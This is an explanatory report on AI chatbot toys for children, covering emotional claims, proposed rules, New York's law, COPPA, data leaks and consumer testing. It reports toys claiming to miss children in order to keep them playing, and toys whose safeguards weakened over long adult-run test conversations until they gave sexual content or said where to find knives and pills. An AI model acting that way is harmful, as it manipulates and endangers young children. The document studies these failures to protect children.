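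Miko 3 also gave the answer most likely to alarm a parent. When asked how it would feel if the tester left, it said, "I would feel very sad if you went away", and added, "You mean a lot to me". The question was a leading one, but a four-year-old is quite likely to ask it too. In its ordinary mode, the robot seemed to retain nothing from one question to the next. When a tester told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer.

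Some of these replies look more like software errors than a deliberate attempt to keep children playing. An offer to make a square gives a child little reason to stay, and Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the music was meant to draw a child back. The testers were adults, so the tests don't show whether such replies make a child play longer. A rule should apply to these replies regardless of their intent or effect.

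The toys' greetings are easier to attribute to the companies, which could change them quickly. Miko 3 came with a card addressed to "Dear best buddy", Kumma called itself "your best AI friend" in its default opening line, and Grok introduced itself as "your cheeky rocket buddy".

### Attachment to characters and robots

Children were attached to characters long before toys could converse. In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Horton and Wohl described how television audiences come to feel that they know a performer who has never heard of them. Psychologists call such one-sided relationships parasocial, and a child's love for Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet, is an example.

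A child's relationship with a character can help her learn. *Toddlers' Learning From Socially Meaningful Video Characters* (Lauricella, Gola and Calvert, 2011) found that toddlers learned to nest cups in order of size better from a video of Elmo than from one of a character they didn't know. A toy company can therefore give an honest reason for wanting a child to be fond of its bear. But that fondness would presumably also help her learn something false from the bear.

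The best-known study of children's bonds with a machine is *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go Into the Closet Now"* (Kahn et al., 2012). Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. An experimenter then interrupted a game to put the robot away in a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets, but they also thought that people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to treat it as a social being.

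Robovie had told the children that it was frightened, so the study shows how children respond when a machine claims feelings as well as how they regard machines in general. The study is also old, and its youngest participants were nine. Newer research has used toys that can do more on their own. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of toys that simulated emotions and remembered earlier conversations. Children saw these toys as social beings even when the toys responded unexpectedly. In another study, some teenagers who had started using companion chatbots for play became strongly attached to them and used them too much, though Oh and colleagues caution that this finding can't be applied directly to younger children.

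In Dangol and colleagues' short sessions with Curio's toys, one child hugged a toy and another called it fake. When PIRG tested AI toys in 2025, there were no long-term studies of children who had grown up with one, so claims that these toys will ruin friendships, or that children will outgrow them as they do teddy bears, are predictions.

### What parents want from a machine that pretends

Oh and colleagues interviewed ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15 about AI that could join in pretend play. Most of the parents were well off and nine had graduate degrees, so they don't represent American parents as a whole. They were also discussing an idea, not a toy their children had used.

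Nine of the ten worried that AI would weaken a child's relationships with people, especially if the child became emotionally attached to it. One pointed out that a child will never have a conflict with a robot that does whatever she says. Another wanted children to share their thoughts with their parents and hoped to avoid "having the robot be the best friend".

The same parents also saw possible benefits. Seven imagined that AI would lighten their load, and three said that playing pretend with small children was mentally exhausting. One suggested that it could have "healthy disagreements" with a child who finds socialising difficult, to help her practise dealing with conflict. Some liked the idea of a family game in which AI supplied characters or ideas while a parent played too. Even so, half of the parents broadly opposed their children using it.

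These parents wanted the child to lead the game and the machine to have no role outside it, so a filter for bad words would satisfy hardly any of them. One said that an imaginary friend helps to build a world but "is not helping you decide what to do for school".

### Puppets and storybook rabbits have feelings too

A toy maker could fairly ask why its bear may not say "I love you" when Elmo may. Storybook rabbits get lonely, and a father speaking for his daughter's teddy bear may say that it missed her while she was at nursery, without anyone accusing him of deceiving her. If a rule forbids a talking bear from saying such things, the maker may produce something like Gabbo, which refuses imaginary presents because it can't open them.

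Pretending seems to be good for children. Oh and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 34 studies that linked pretend play with social competence, and an experiment in which dramatic pretend games improved four-year-olds' control of their emotions. They also cite Lillard and colleagues, who doubt that the evidence shows that pretending causes such broad benefits. The quality of the play appears to matter more than the amount, and a toy that does most of the inventing leaves the child less to do.

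A child decides what her silent teddy bear feels, so if she leaves it on the bed and goes to play with a friend, it is sad only if she wants it to be. Miko 3's software expressed sadness itself in a conversation about leaving, so the child didn't imagine that sadness and can't decide that the toy isn't sad.

Elmo expresses the same affection to every child who is watching, and he doesn't protest when one of them turns off the television. But a talking toy responds to what one child has just done, so "I'd be sad if you went" gives her a reason to stay. The father with the squeaky voice responds to her too, but he really did miss her, and he can see her face and will stop if she gets upset.

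The maker's objection is therefore a good reason to protect make-believe, but not to let a toy claim feelings outside it. One parent interviewed by Oh and colleagues suggested a sensible limit for role-playing chatbots, which was that a character hurt in an adventure could be sad but shouldn't seem depressed in a way that took the child out of the game. Under the same rule, a toy bear could play a frightened dragon or a jealous king in a game the child has started, but it couldn't claim, as itself, to love, miss or need the child.

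If a child offers a toy an imaginary present, the toy could say, "A present! What's inside?" This reply continues the game without claiming anything about the toy, and the child still gets to invent what is in the box.

A girl may tell her toy bear, "You be the baby, and cry when I go to work." The bear should cry, because she has asked it to pretend. But three-year-olds don't always announce when a game begins or ends, and speech software that mistakes "I'm sad" for "you're sad" will sometimes miss the change. If she asks "Are you really sad?", the bear should stop pretending and tell her that it isn't. If the software can't determine whether she is playing, it should treat the question as serious.

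### Five rules for a toy's account of itself

The toy should say plainly that it is a machine when a child first uses it and whenever she asks. "I'm a toy with a computer inside" is better than "I'm an AI", which means little to a four-year-old. Reminding her every few minutes would probably work no better than the announcements before television commercials. A reminder also won't prevent attachment by itself, because people often treat a machine that talks like a person as a social being even when they know what it is.

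**A toy should not claim to have feelings or to be a child's friend.** It should not say "I missed you" or "You're my best friend". It also should not invent harmless-sounding details about itself, such as a favourite colour, unless it is playing a character. It can still be warm by saying things like "That was a funny story", which don't claim a feeling.

**A toy should end the conversation when asked.** One short goodbye is enough, and the toy should not follow it with a question or an offer of another game. The Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 already require companion services to stop promptly. The toy must also recognise the ways small children say they want to stop, such as "I'm going to play with my friends".

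**A toy should never ask for secrets or promise to keep them.** A secret told to a talking toy usually goes to a company's server. Most of the children in Kahn and colleagues' study thought that the robot Robovie could be trusted with secrets, and a toy shouldn't encourage that belief. If a child offers to tell it a secret, it can say, "I can't keep secrets. You can tell a grown-up you trust."

**The toy should direct a distressed child to an adult.** It should first acknowledge what she has said, because just telling her to find someone else would brush her off. It also shouldn't always send her to her parents. If she says that her father hurts her, the toy should suggest other adults, such as a teacher or a grandmother. One parent in the study by Oh and colleagues wanted an alert whenever a child's emotions were unusually strong. That would help most families, but an automatic message to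 this child's father could put her in danger.

The rule against claiming feelings would have improved Gabbo's reply even in its worst misunderstanding. If the software again heard "you're sad", a toy that doesn't claim a mood might answer, "I'm a toy, so I don't get sad. Are you sad?" That question would give the boy a second chance to tell the toy how he feels.

### New York's law on chatbots that pose as friends

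On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that addresses many of the same issues and takes effect on 1 January 2027. She said companies shouldn't sell children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend to be "their friend or more" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. It applies to generative AI that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It never mentions toys, but it appears to cover a toy bear that runs on a language model. New York has separately passed a temporary ban on selling AI toys.

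Under the law, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions", or imply that it has a personal relationship with her. It may not flatter her, make emotional appeals, offer personal opinions or ask about her feelings unless it is responding directly to something she said. It also may not encourage her to keep their conversations secret, isolate herself or avoid seeking help. A chatbot that said "I'm your friend and I missed you" would break at least two of these rules.

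Companies must leave these features off unless they have established that a user is an adult, and the user's word alone is not enough. A toy seller therefore couldn't avoid the law by putting a higher age on the listing. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

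| Proposed rule | A line that breaks it | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Say plainly that it is a machine | "I'm alive, just like you." | Prohibits the line, but this law doesn't require the toy to say what it is |
| Claim no feelings or friendship | "You're my best friend." | Prohibits it, with no exception for make-believe |
| End the conversation when asked | "Bummer. One more game?" | Probably prohibits "Bummer", but has no rule on stopping |
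| Never ask for secrets or promise to keep them | "Tell me a secret. I won't tell Mum." | Prohibits encouraging secrecy, but not simply asking for a secret |
| Send distress to an adult | "Don't worry! Let's keep the fun going." | Prohibits discouraging a child from getting help, but this law doesn't require the toy to suggest it |

The law's main weakness for young children is how it treats make-believe. The ban on claimed emotions covers a chatbot that suggests it is a "real or fictional" character with human emotions. A toy bear could apparently still tell a story about a sad fox, but if the child said "You be the fox," the bear might break the law by acting sad. The exceptions cover customer service, tools limited to research or technical help, and a business's internal systems, but not games. The attorney general can write regulations and should use them to allow pretend play, if the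 law permits it.

The ban on personal opinions is also clumsy. It would rightly stop the smart speaker from claiming that its favourite colour was red, but it could also stop a toy bear from answering a racist remark with "I don't think anyone is bad because of their skin". The bear could still say "Nobody is bad because of their skin". A court may treat the ban as a restriction on speech, even though the law calls it a design feature. A ban on telling children that a machine has feelings should be easier to defend, because it concerns a false claim about the product.

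Others have complained about the law's breadth. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version, partly because it would cover educational tools. That objection has some force for a teenager's homework helper, which might reasonably say which of two essay plans it prefers, but much less for a toy bear, which can teach the alphabet without claiming to be anyone's friend.

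### Two conversations, rewritten

When the five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you," the toy should have accepted her affection without returning it. Gibson suggested to Dezeen that it could call this sweet, say that it is just a toy and a bot, so it doesn't have "feelings like you do", and invite a hug. She added that families would need to test the reply. Her suggestion is far better than a reminder about guidelines, though a child might take "feelings like you do" to mean that the toy has feelings of some other kind. A shorter version would be, "Thank you! I'm a toy, so I can't feel love. But you can hug me."

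Some five-year-olds may hear this explanation as a rejection. A maker can find out by asking children what they think the toy meant and whether they think they did anything wrong. If the explanation upsets them, the toy can instead say, "Thank you! Do you want a hug?" This is also honest, because it makes no claim about love. The toy can save the explanation for a child who asks whether it loves her back.

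When asked "How will you feel if I go?", Miko 3 could simply have said, "I'm a robot, so I won't be sad. Have fun! Bye!" and then stayed quiet, without a frightened face or a nursery rhyme. Some children would prefer a robot that misses them, and they can still pretend that this one does.

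## What a toy may record and remember

When a toy bear seems to remember a child, the company's software has stored something she said and added it to the text sent to the language model with her next question. The model itself keeps no memory of earlier conversations. The software may store whole conversations or only short notes, such as "Mia, 4, afraid of the dark, wants a puppy".

Those notes make the bear better company, because it can tell Mia a story about a badger with a torch and doesn't have to ask her name every morning. They probably also make it more persuasive. The bear would be stating a belief if it told every child that angels exist. Telling Mia "An angel stays by your bed when it's dark" three days after she admitted her fear also offers her something she badly wants to be true. The experiments on children's trust didn't test a machine that used what it knew about the child,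 so the size of the effect is unknown.

Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) warns that children often confide in a favourite toy and don't fully understand that it is recording them. Education Week reports that AI toys collect a child's emotional tone as well as her words, even in her bedroom.

What a toy remembers can differ greatly from what the company keeps. Miko 3 immediately forgot a tester's favourite colour, but Miko's privacy policy allowed the company to store biometric data for up to three years after a family last used the product, according to a letter from two US senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). Parents who see a toy forget what it was told may wrongly assume that the company hasn't kept any data either.

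Parents can also use the records to learn what a toy said to their child. Mia's mother wasn't in the room when the bear mentioned the angel, and unless Mia tells her, she can find out only if someone saved the conversation.

### COPPA's duties, in order

The main American law on these records is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The FTC enforces it through a rule whose current text is in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*. The rule covers online services aimed at children under 13, including internet-connected toys. A seller can't avoid the rule just by listing a plush rabbit for ages 16 to 18, because the FTC also considers the characters, the marketing and who uses the product.

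Before a child says anything to the toy, the company must tell her parents directly what it will collect, how it will use the information and who else will receive it. It must also post a fuller notice online.

The company then needs verifiable consent, which means making a reasonable effort to check that the person who agrees is the child's parent. It can check a payment card or a government ID, have the parent call trained staff, or ask multiple-choice questions that a twelve-year-old in the household couldn't answer. A company that discloses nothing to outsiders may use a simpler exchange of emails or text messages.

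Even with a parent's consent, a company may not make a game or other activity depend on a child giving more information than the activity reasonably needs. A bear has to hear Mia's question to answer it, but it doesn't need her surname. Public Citizen's *AI During the Holiday* criticizes AI toys that stop working if parents opt out of data collection. COPPA lets a company end its service to a child whose parent refuses further collection, but not because the parent refused to provide data the toy doesn't need.

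Once the company holds the information, it must keep it secure, show it to the parent on request and delete it if she asks. The company must also delete the information when it no longer needs it. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation per day, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

### What changed in April 2026

The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. It explained its reasons at length in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025).

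A recording of a child's voice already counted as personal information. The amended rule adds voiceprints, the measurements that let software recognise who is speaking, even if the company never uses them to identify anyone. The FTC had proposed a much wider phrase, "data derived from voice data", but dropped it after critics said it was vague and could hamper products such as connected toys. A guess about Mia's mood from her tone of voice is therefore not a biometric identifier. It probably still counts as personal information once the company attaches it to her account, because the rule covers information about a child that a company collects from her and combines with an identifier.

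Parents must now be able to let their child use the toy without letting the company share the child's information with third parties, unless the toy can't work without that sharing. Any other sharing requires separate consent. The FTC said explicitly that disclosing data for advertising, for payment or to train artificial intelligence is not integral to a service. A toy maker that lets its model supplier train on Mia's conversations therefore needs her parents' consent for that training as well as for her use of the toy.

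The old rule let companies keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary, and critics feared that some would take this to mean forever. The new rule forbids indefinite retention and requires companies to publish a policy stating the purpose, the business need and a deadline for deletion. kidSAFE, a private certification programme, asked for an exception for products with lifetime subscriptions, but the FTC refused. The rule sets no maximum period, so Miko's three-year retention may be lawful if the company can explain why it needs to keep the data that long, as the senators asked it to do.

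The last change allows a company to record a child's spoken question without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the question, does not disclose it and deletes it immediately. The FTC had followed this approach since its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), and the amendment made it part of the rule.

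Few AI toys are likely to qualify for the exception. Under the 2017 policy, a company lost it if its product asked for a child's name, according to JD Supra, which publishes articles by lawyers. If a child says her name and address aloud and the company converts the speech to text, it may have collected that information even if it deletes the audio, according to another JD Supra article. The exception suits a bear with no account and no memory, but Mia's mother couldn't check what such a bear had taught her daughter.

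### The doll that Germany banned, and four American cases

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll that sent children's questions over the internet to a speech-recognition company, Nuance. In December 2016 American consumer and privacy groups complained to the FTC that Cayla's makers collected children's voices without proper notice or consent. The doll's Bluetooth connection also had no password, so a stranger nearby could connect a phone to it and listen or talk to the child.

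The FTC announced no case against Cayla's makers. Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, acted within three months. German law prohibits transmitters disguised as ordinary objects. The rule was meant for spying equipment, but in February 2017 the agency decided that it covered Cayla. It took the doll off the market and told parents to destroy it. The law was quick to apply because the agency didn't have to prove that anyone had misused a recording. But the law was also crude, since the only remedy was to get rid of the doll.

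The FTC brought its first privacy case about connected toys in January 2018, against VTech, a Hong Kong company. VTech's Kid Connect app let children send texts and audio files to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC alleged that VTech had collected data from hundreds of thousands of children without proper notice and consent, and had failed to secure the data. A hacker had broken into the company's systems in 2015. VTech paid $650,000 and had to set up a security programme, with independent audits for 20 years.

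The 2023 Alexa case against Amazon is the closest precedent for AI toys because it concerned children's speech to a machine that answers. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and kept written transcripts when parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon wanted the recordings partly to improve Alexa's understanding of children. It agreed to pay $25 million and was ordered to delete inactive child accounts and some recordings. The order also barred it from improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete.

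A toy company has the same motive as Amazon to keep children's recordings, because every conversation with a toy bear could add to a library of children's speech like ToyTalk's.

Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. According to the FTC, its Android app contained another company's software kit, JPush, which collected children's locations without notifying parents or getting their consent. The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data* reports that JPush allowed its developer to use the locations for advertising. Apitor claimed in its privacy policy that it complied with COPPA. JPush's own policy mentioned location tracking, so Apitor could apparently have discovered the problem by reading it.

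The September 2025 settlement requires Apitor to follow COPPA, file a compliance report after a year, and delete the data unless parents consent. The $500,000 penalty is suspended because Apitor can't pay it, so the company owes nothing unless it misstated its finances. Alston & Bird's *Flurry of FTC Activity Shows Enforcement Emphasis on Youth Protection* (2025) notes that the FTC didn't require an independent auditor, as it often had before. A suspended penalty won't deter the small vendors who sell many AI toys.

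Disney settled the same week, for $10 million. The FTC alleged that it had put children's videos on YouTube without marking them "Made for Kids", the label that turns off targeted advertising and some data collection. Disney neither admitted nor denied this. A federal judge approved the order in December 2025. For ten years, Disney must review how it labels its videos, though it can stop sooner if YouTube adopts reliable age checks. The case is relevant to sellers of AI toys because Disney's alleged mistake was to give a children's product the wrong audience label.

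### Leaks and letters in 2026

Nobody seems to have brought a COPPA case against a maker of conversational AI toys yet. The first page of the FTC's list of children's privacy matters showed none in spring 2026. Regulators were still pursuing larger companies. In August TikTok agreed to a $400 million settlement over charges that it let children under 13 bypass its restricted "Kids Mode" (MediaPost, *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M*, 2026). A month later a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*, 2026).

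Senators have done more than the FTC to investigate AI toys. In February 2026, staff of Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot. They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the robots' spoken replies since December, from thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of conversations. The replies often included names and details of the conversations, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office. *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (700WLW, 2026) reported that Miko closed the database after learning of the problem.

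The senators had earlier asked Miko about COPPA, and the company had cited its certification by kidSAFE. They now asked what tests kidSAFE had done. kidSAFE runs one of the programmes that the FTC approves to check companies' compliance, and the COPPA rule treats a company that follows an approved programme's guidelines as complying with COPPA's main duties. While the FTC was amending the rule, kidSAFE objected that a comprehensive review of a company's privacy and security programme was beyond the competence of such programmes, but the FTC required them to do it anyway. A privacy seal is not proof that someone has tried to break into the toy.

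Another company, Bondu, exposed more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats, with names, birthdates and family details, through a web console, according to a summary of news coverage in ci-pub.pages.dev's *AI Toys Raise Child Privacy Risks* (2026). Senator Hassan has been asking the company about the exposure.

The FTC has also been studying how chatbots affect children and teenagers. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor these effects. It can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. None of the seven is a toy maker, though OpenAI's models run in some toys. The inquiry is closer to the question of teaching than the COPPA cases are, because it covers how conversations affect children as well as what happens to their data. But the FTC's list included no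 findings from it in spring 2026, and such studies can take years. The agency began studying social media and video companies in 2020 and published its report in 2024.

### One sentence, three companies

Suppose Mia tells her bear, Bramble, "I'm scared of the dark and my brother Sam laughs at me." Bramble's maker buys speech recognition from one company and a language model from another. This arrangement is common. PIRG found that Curio's privacy policy named three outside companies that might collect children's data: Kids Web Services (which handles parents' consent), Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services (which include speech recognition) and OpenAI (quoted by techyes.pages.dev).

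| Stage | What happens | What COPPA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before Mia speaks | Her mother opens an account | Notice of what the maker collects and who receives it, then verifiable consent |
| Toy maker's server | The recording arrives | Reasonable security, and no use beyond what the notice describes |
| Speech service | Software turns the recording into text | Written assurance from the service that it will protect the recording, and separate consent if it keeps the recording to train its own software |
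| Toy maker's server again | The software saves "afraid of the dark, brother Sam" to Mia's account | A stated reason for keeping the note and a deadline for deleting it |
| Model supplier | The model receives the text and notes and writes a reply | The same written assurance, and separate consent if the supplier trains on the text |
| Parents' app | Mia's mother looks at the account | A way for her to review the information and have it deleted |

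The toy maker is responsible at every stage, as Apitor found. It can't fulfil these duties without knowing what its suppliers do with the data, and parents can't judge a notice that leaves this out. In its disclaimer, Miko said it might share some data with "third-party game developers and advertising partners", according to The National (2025). Under the amended rule, a toy maker must state the recipients' identities or specific categories and the purpose of each disclosure, and must get separate consent to share data with the advertisers.

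Even a careful company's toy will record visiting children without their parents' consent. If Mia's friend Leo is playing in her room, the bear records him too. Fairplay raises this problem, and the consent process can't solve it because the company doesn't know Leo is there.

Each copy of a child's data makes deletion harder. The senators asked Miko how it removes the data from backups, logs and other companies' systems. If the model supplier has already trained on Mia's sentence, deleting the text won't reliably remove its effect on the model. Her parents' best chance of preventing that training is to refuse the separate consent at the start.

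### What a toy can teach while obeying COPPA

None of the duties in the table covers Bramble's reply. The maker could give perfect notice, obtain consent, delete recordings within seconds and share nothing with advertisers, and COPPA would still allow Bramble to tell Mia that demons live in the dark and take disobedient children.

The cases have the same limit. The FTC acted against VTech, Amazon, Apitor and Disney over the data they collected, kept, shared or failed to protect, not over what a product told a child. Germany banned the Cayla doll because of its microphone. The Norwegian Consumer Council also criticised the doll's scripted lines about loving Disney films as hidden marketing, but a doll with the same lines and no radio would have been legal under the law Germany used to ban Cayla.

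COPPA restricts persuasion indirectly, because a company can't exploit a child's fear once it has deleted the record of it. The company must also tell parents how it uses their child's information, but the FTC accepts personalising content as a purpose if the company discloses it. A mother who reads "to personalise your child's experience" won't guess that the toy may tell her frightened child there is an angel beside the bed.

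A legislature could prohibit toys from using what they remember to sell things or promote a religion, but it would have to word the law carefully. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing but let others use them for other purposes. A ban that applied only to certain messages from toys could fail for the same reason. A law that limited what toys remember, however the memories were used, would be safer. Unless a parent chose otherwise, a toy for young children could remember a child's first name, favourite animals and the story they were in the middle of, but would forget fears, family quarrels and illnesses when the conversation ended.

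Some parents would want Bramble to remember that Mia is afraid of the dark, so that it doesn't tell her a ghost story at bedtime. They could enter that themselves, and would then know what information the toy was using.

### Deleting conversations or letting parents read them

The Bondu leak is a strong argument for deleting every transcript, but without them parents can't check what a toy taught, and complaints become almost impossible to prove. If a mother says a toy bear told her daughter about demons, the company can ask the bear the same question and get a harmless answer. That wouldn't show what the bear told her daughter, because its answers vary and the company may have updated it since.

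COPPA lets a company keep a conversation for a purpose it has disclosed, such as parental review, if the company sets a deadline for deleting it and meets that deadline. The company therefore doesn't have to choose between these dangers.

The bigger problem is that parents may have a right to see only the child's half of the conversation. COPPA lets them review personal information "collected from the child". Mia's remark about the dark clearly qualifies once the company has linked it to her account. Bramble's reply came from the company, so on a literal reading the company could show Mia's mother everything her daughter said but leave out the bear's replies. A toy's replies matter more for judging what it teaches, so a law on AI toys should give parents a right to see both sides of the conversation.

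The conflict becomes easier to manage if the rule treats different records differently:

- **The recording of the child's voice.** The company should delete this as soon as it has the text, because it identifies her and adds little to what a parent needs to know.
- **The full transcript.** Parents should be able to read this for about 30 days, after which the company deletes it unless they save a copy. They should also be able to delete it sooner.
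- **A sample of the toy's replies.** The company should keep this for auditors for perhaps a year, without names or account details, along with the system prompt and the version of the model that produced each reply.

The thirty-day limit is based on judgement, not research. It gives a busy parent several chances to read the transcripts and limits how much a thief could take. The company could reduce the risk further by storing encrypted transcripts on the family's own phone, so that a single break-in couldn't expose 50,000 children's conversations. A parent who lost the phone would lose the transcripts too, but that seems acceptable.

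Removing names from the replies won't always protect a family's privacy, because toys repeat what children tell them, as the Miko files showed. Deleting the name is enough for "It's all right to be scared, Mia", but "I'm sorry your brother laughed at you" reveals something about the family without naming anyone. Auditors therefore need a sample small enough for a person to check before anyone else sees it. Some replies will also be hard to judge without the child's question. "Yes, that's right" could be an answer about dinosaurs or demons, so the company may need to add a short description of the subject.

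A parent's access can also harm the child. At four, Mia has little need to keep secrets from her mother, but a twelve-year-old using the same product may reasonably object to her mother reading everything. If a child's father hurts her, a transcript could be as dangerous as an automatic alert, because he may be the one who reads it. The company could hide passages that its software flags as sensitive, but the software would miss some and hide many harmless ones, and a gap in the transcript might make him suspicious.

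The toy should at least tell children, in words they understand, "The grown-ups at home can read what we say." Some children would then stop confiding in it. A frightened child might lose a chance to say what is wrong, but she would no longer be telling her father without knowing it.

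## Testing whether a toy keeps to its rules

Someone has to talk to a toy before children do to catch bad answers early, because a parent who reads a transcript sees them only after the child has heard them. A rule about what a toy may teach is useful only to the extent that this testing can show whether the toy follows it. So far, consumer groups and journalists have done most of the public testing.

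### An hour with a teddy bear

For PIRG's 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four toys and tested three of them, Grok, Miko 3 and Kumma. The fourth, Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for testing. The researchers set the age to five where the toy allowed it. They examined what the toys would say about dangerous or sensitive subjects, what they did to keep a child playing, what data they collected and what parents could control.

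Parental controls were the easiest to test, because the testers could compare a claim with a measurement. One week they used Miko 3 for more than an hour, but the parents' app reported 19 minutes.

To test conversation, the testers asked the toys about household dangers, drugs, sex and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about mature subjects, though Kumma often gave some information first. They differed more on household dangers. Grok would say only where to find plastic bags. Miko 3 would also say where to find matches, and Kumma would say where to find both of these as well as knives and pills.

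The toys differed much more in the long conversations. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, discussed sexual subjects in detail and introduced some that the testers hadn't mentioned. Grok and Miko 3 kept to their limits, though Miko 3 forgot each question so quickly that it never really had a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A tester who asks only one question will therefore miss failures like Kumma's.

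The testers were adults, who were sometimes persistent, and they conceded that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Their results show what a toy can say, not how often a child would hear it. They can prove that a toy has broken a rule containing the word "never", but they can't distinguish a toy that fails in one conversation out of ten from one that fails in one out of ten thousand.

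### Kumma improved and Alilo's bunny didn't

FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear when OpenAI suspended the company a day after PIRG published its report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bear was on sale again by December 2025. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics from the first test. Daily Voice reported that in PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

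This is good evidence that a company can repair a toy's guardrails when it has to. In this case, the company had to act because outsiders bought the bear and published what it said.

A company's statement that it has fixed a toy does not replace testing the toy again. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. The bunny had also failed a year earlier, and Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough.

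Two of the seven toys PIRG tested failed (29 per cent), but this doesn't show what share of all AI toys is unsafe, because PIRG chose which toys to test. Even if it had drawn the seven at random, the result would be consistent with a market-wide failure rate of anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent.

Other groups found similar problems that autumn. NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, whose seller advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. It was describing real atrocities, including the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners during the Second World War, so a test that checked only for accuracy might well have passed it. Other toys in NBC's test switched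 from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple".

In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children had an adult speak as a young child to a plush bunny sold on Amazon and eBay, and reported that it gave sexual responses. Mortimer (2026) writes in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the government is investigating the toy and that campaigners found at least 28 AI toys on sale in the country with no evidence of safety testing. The missing evidence is a more serious finding than the bunny's responses, which come from a small test with one adult and one toy, because nobody outside the companies can say whether the other 27 toys are better.

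Retailers have responded to these tests faster than governments have. In November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the products that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). Giella reports that Amazon removed many more AI toys in December, including Curio's and Miko's along with GoLabs' and Alilo's. Removing them all may have been prudent, but it gives a company little reason to do better than its competitors on a test.

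### Twenty-seven per cent of what?

The most quoted number about AI toys comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which judged 27 per cent of three toys' answers inappropriate for children. Its researchers tested Curio's plush alien Grem, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts set to ages from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions in some sessions and played freely in others, then rated the answers against the organization's own rubric. Their reasons for judging answers inappropriate included references to self-harm and drugs, risky advice, unsafe role-play and poor boundaries.

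The testers chose the questions, and people looking for weaknesses ask harder questions than children usually do, so the 27 per cent figure describes how the toys answered these testers. Common Sense Media compares it with a poll in which only 4 per cent of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But this compares a share of answers with a share of families. If 27 per cent of answers in ordinary play were unsuitable, a child who heard ten answers would have a 96 per cent chance of hearing at least one unsuitable one, so almost every family would have encountered the problem.

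Parents certainly miss some bad answers, and a third of those in the poll weren't sure whether there had been any. But they would have to miss nearly all of them for that to explain the whole gap. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. The youngest age on the accounts was also six, so the figure is weak evidence of how these toys answer when the child's age is set to three in the app.

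In Education Week, the organization's chief executive, Jim Steyer, complains that nobody has tested the toys on children "in a realistic way". He is right, and his complaint also applies to most of the tests described here.

### Writing a rule that a toy can break

Testers cannot check a maker's promise that a toy will be "kind" or avoid "sensitive subjects," so the first step is to replace such promises with statements about what the toy will do.

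| What a maker might promise | What a tester can check | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "Respects your family's beliefs" | Asked whether God is real, the toy says that people disagree, suggests asking the family and gives no view of its own | Any trained rater |
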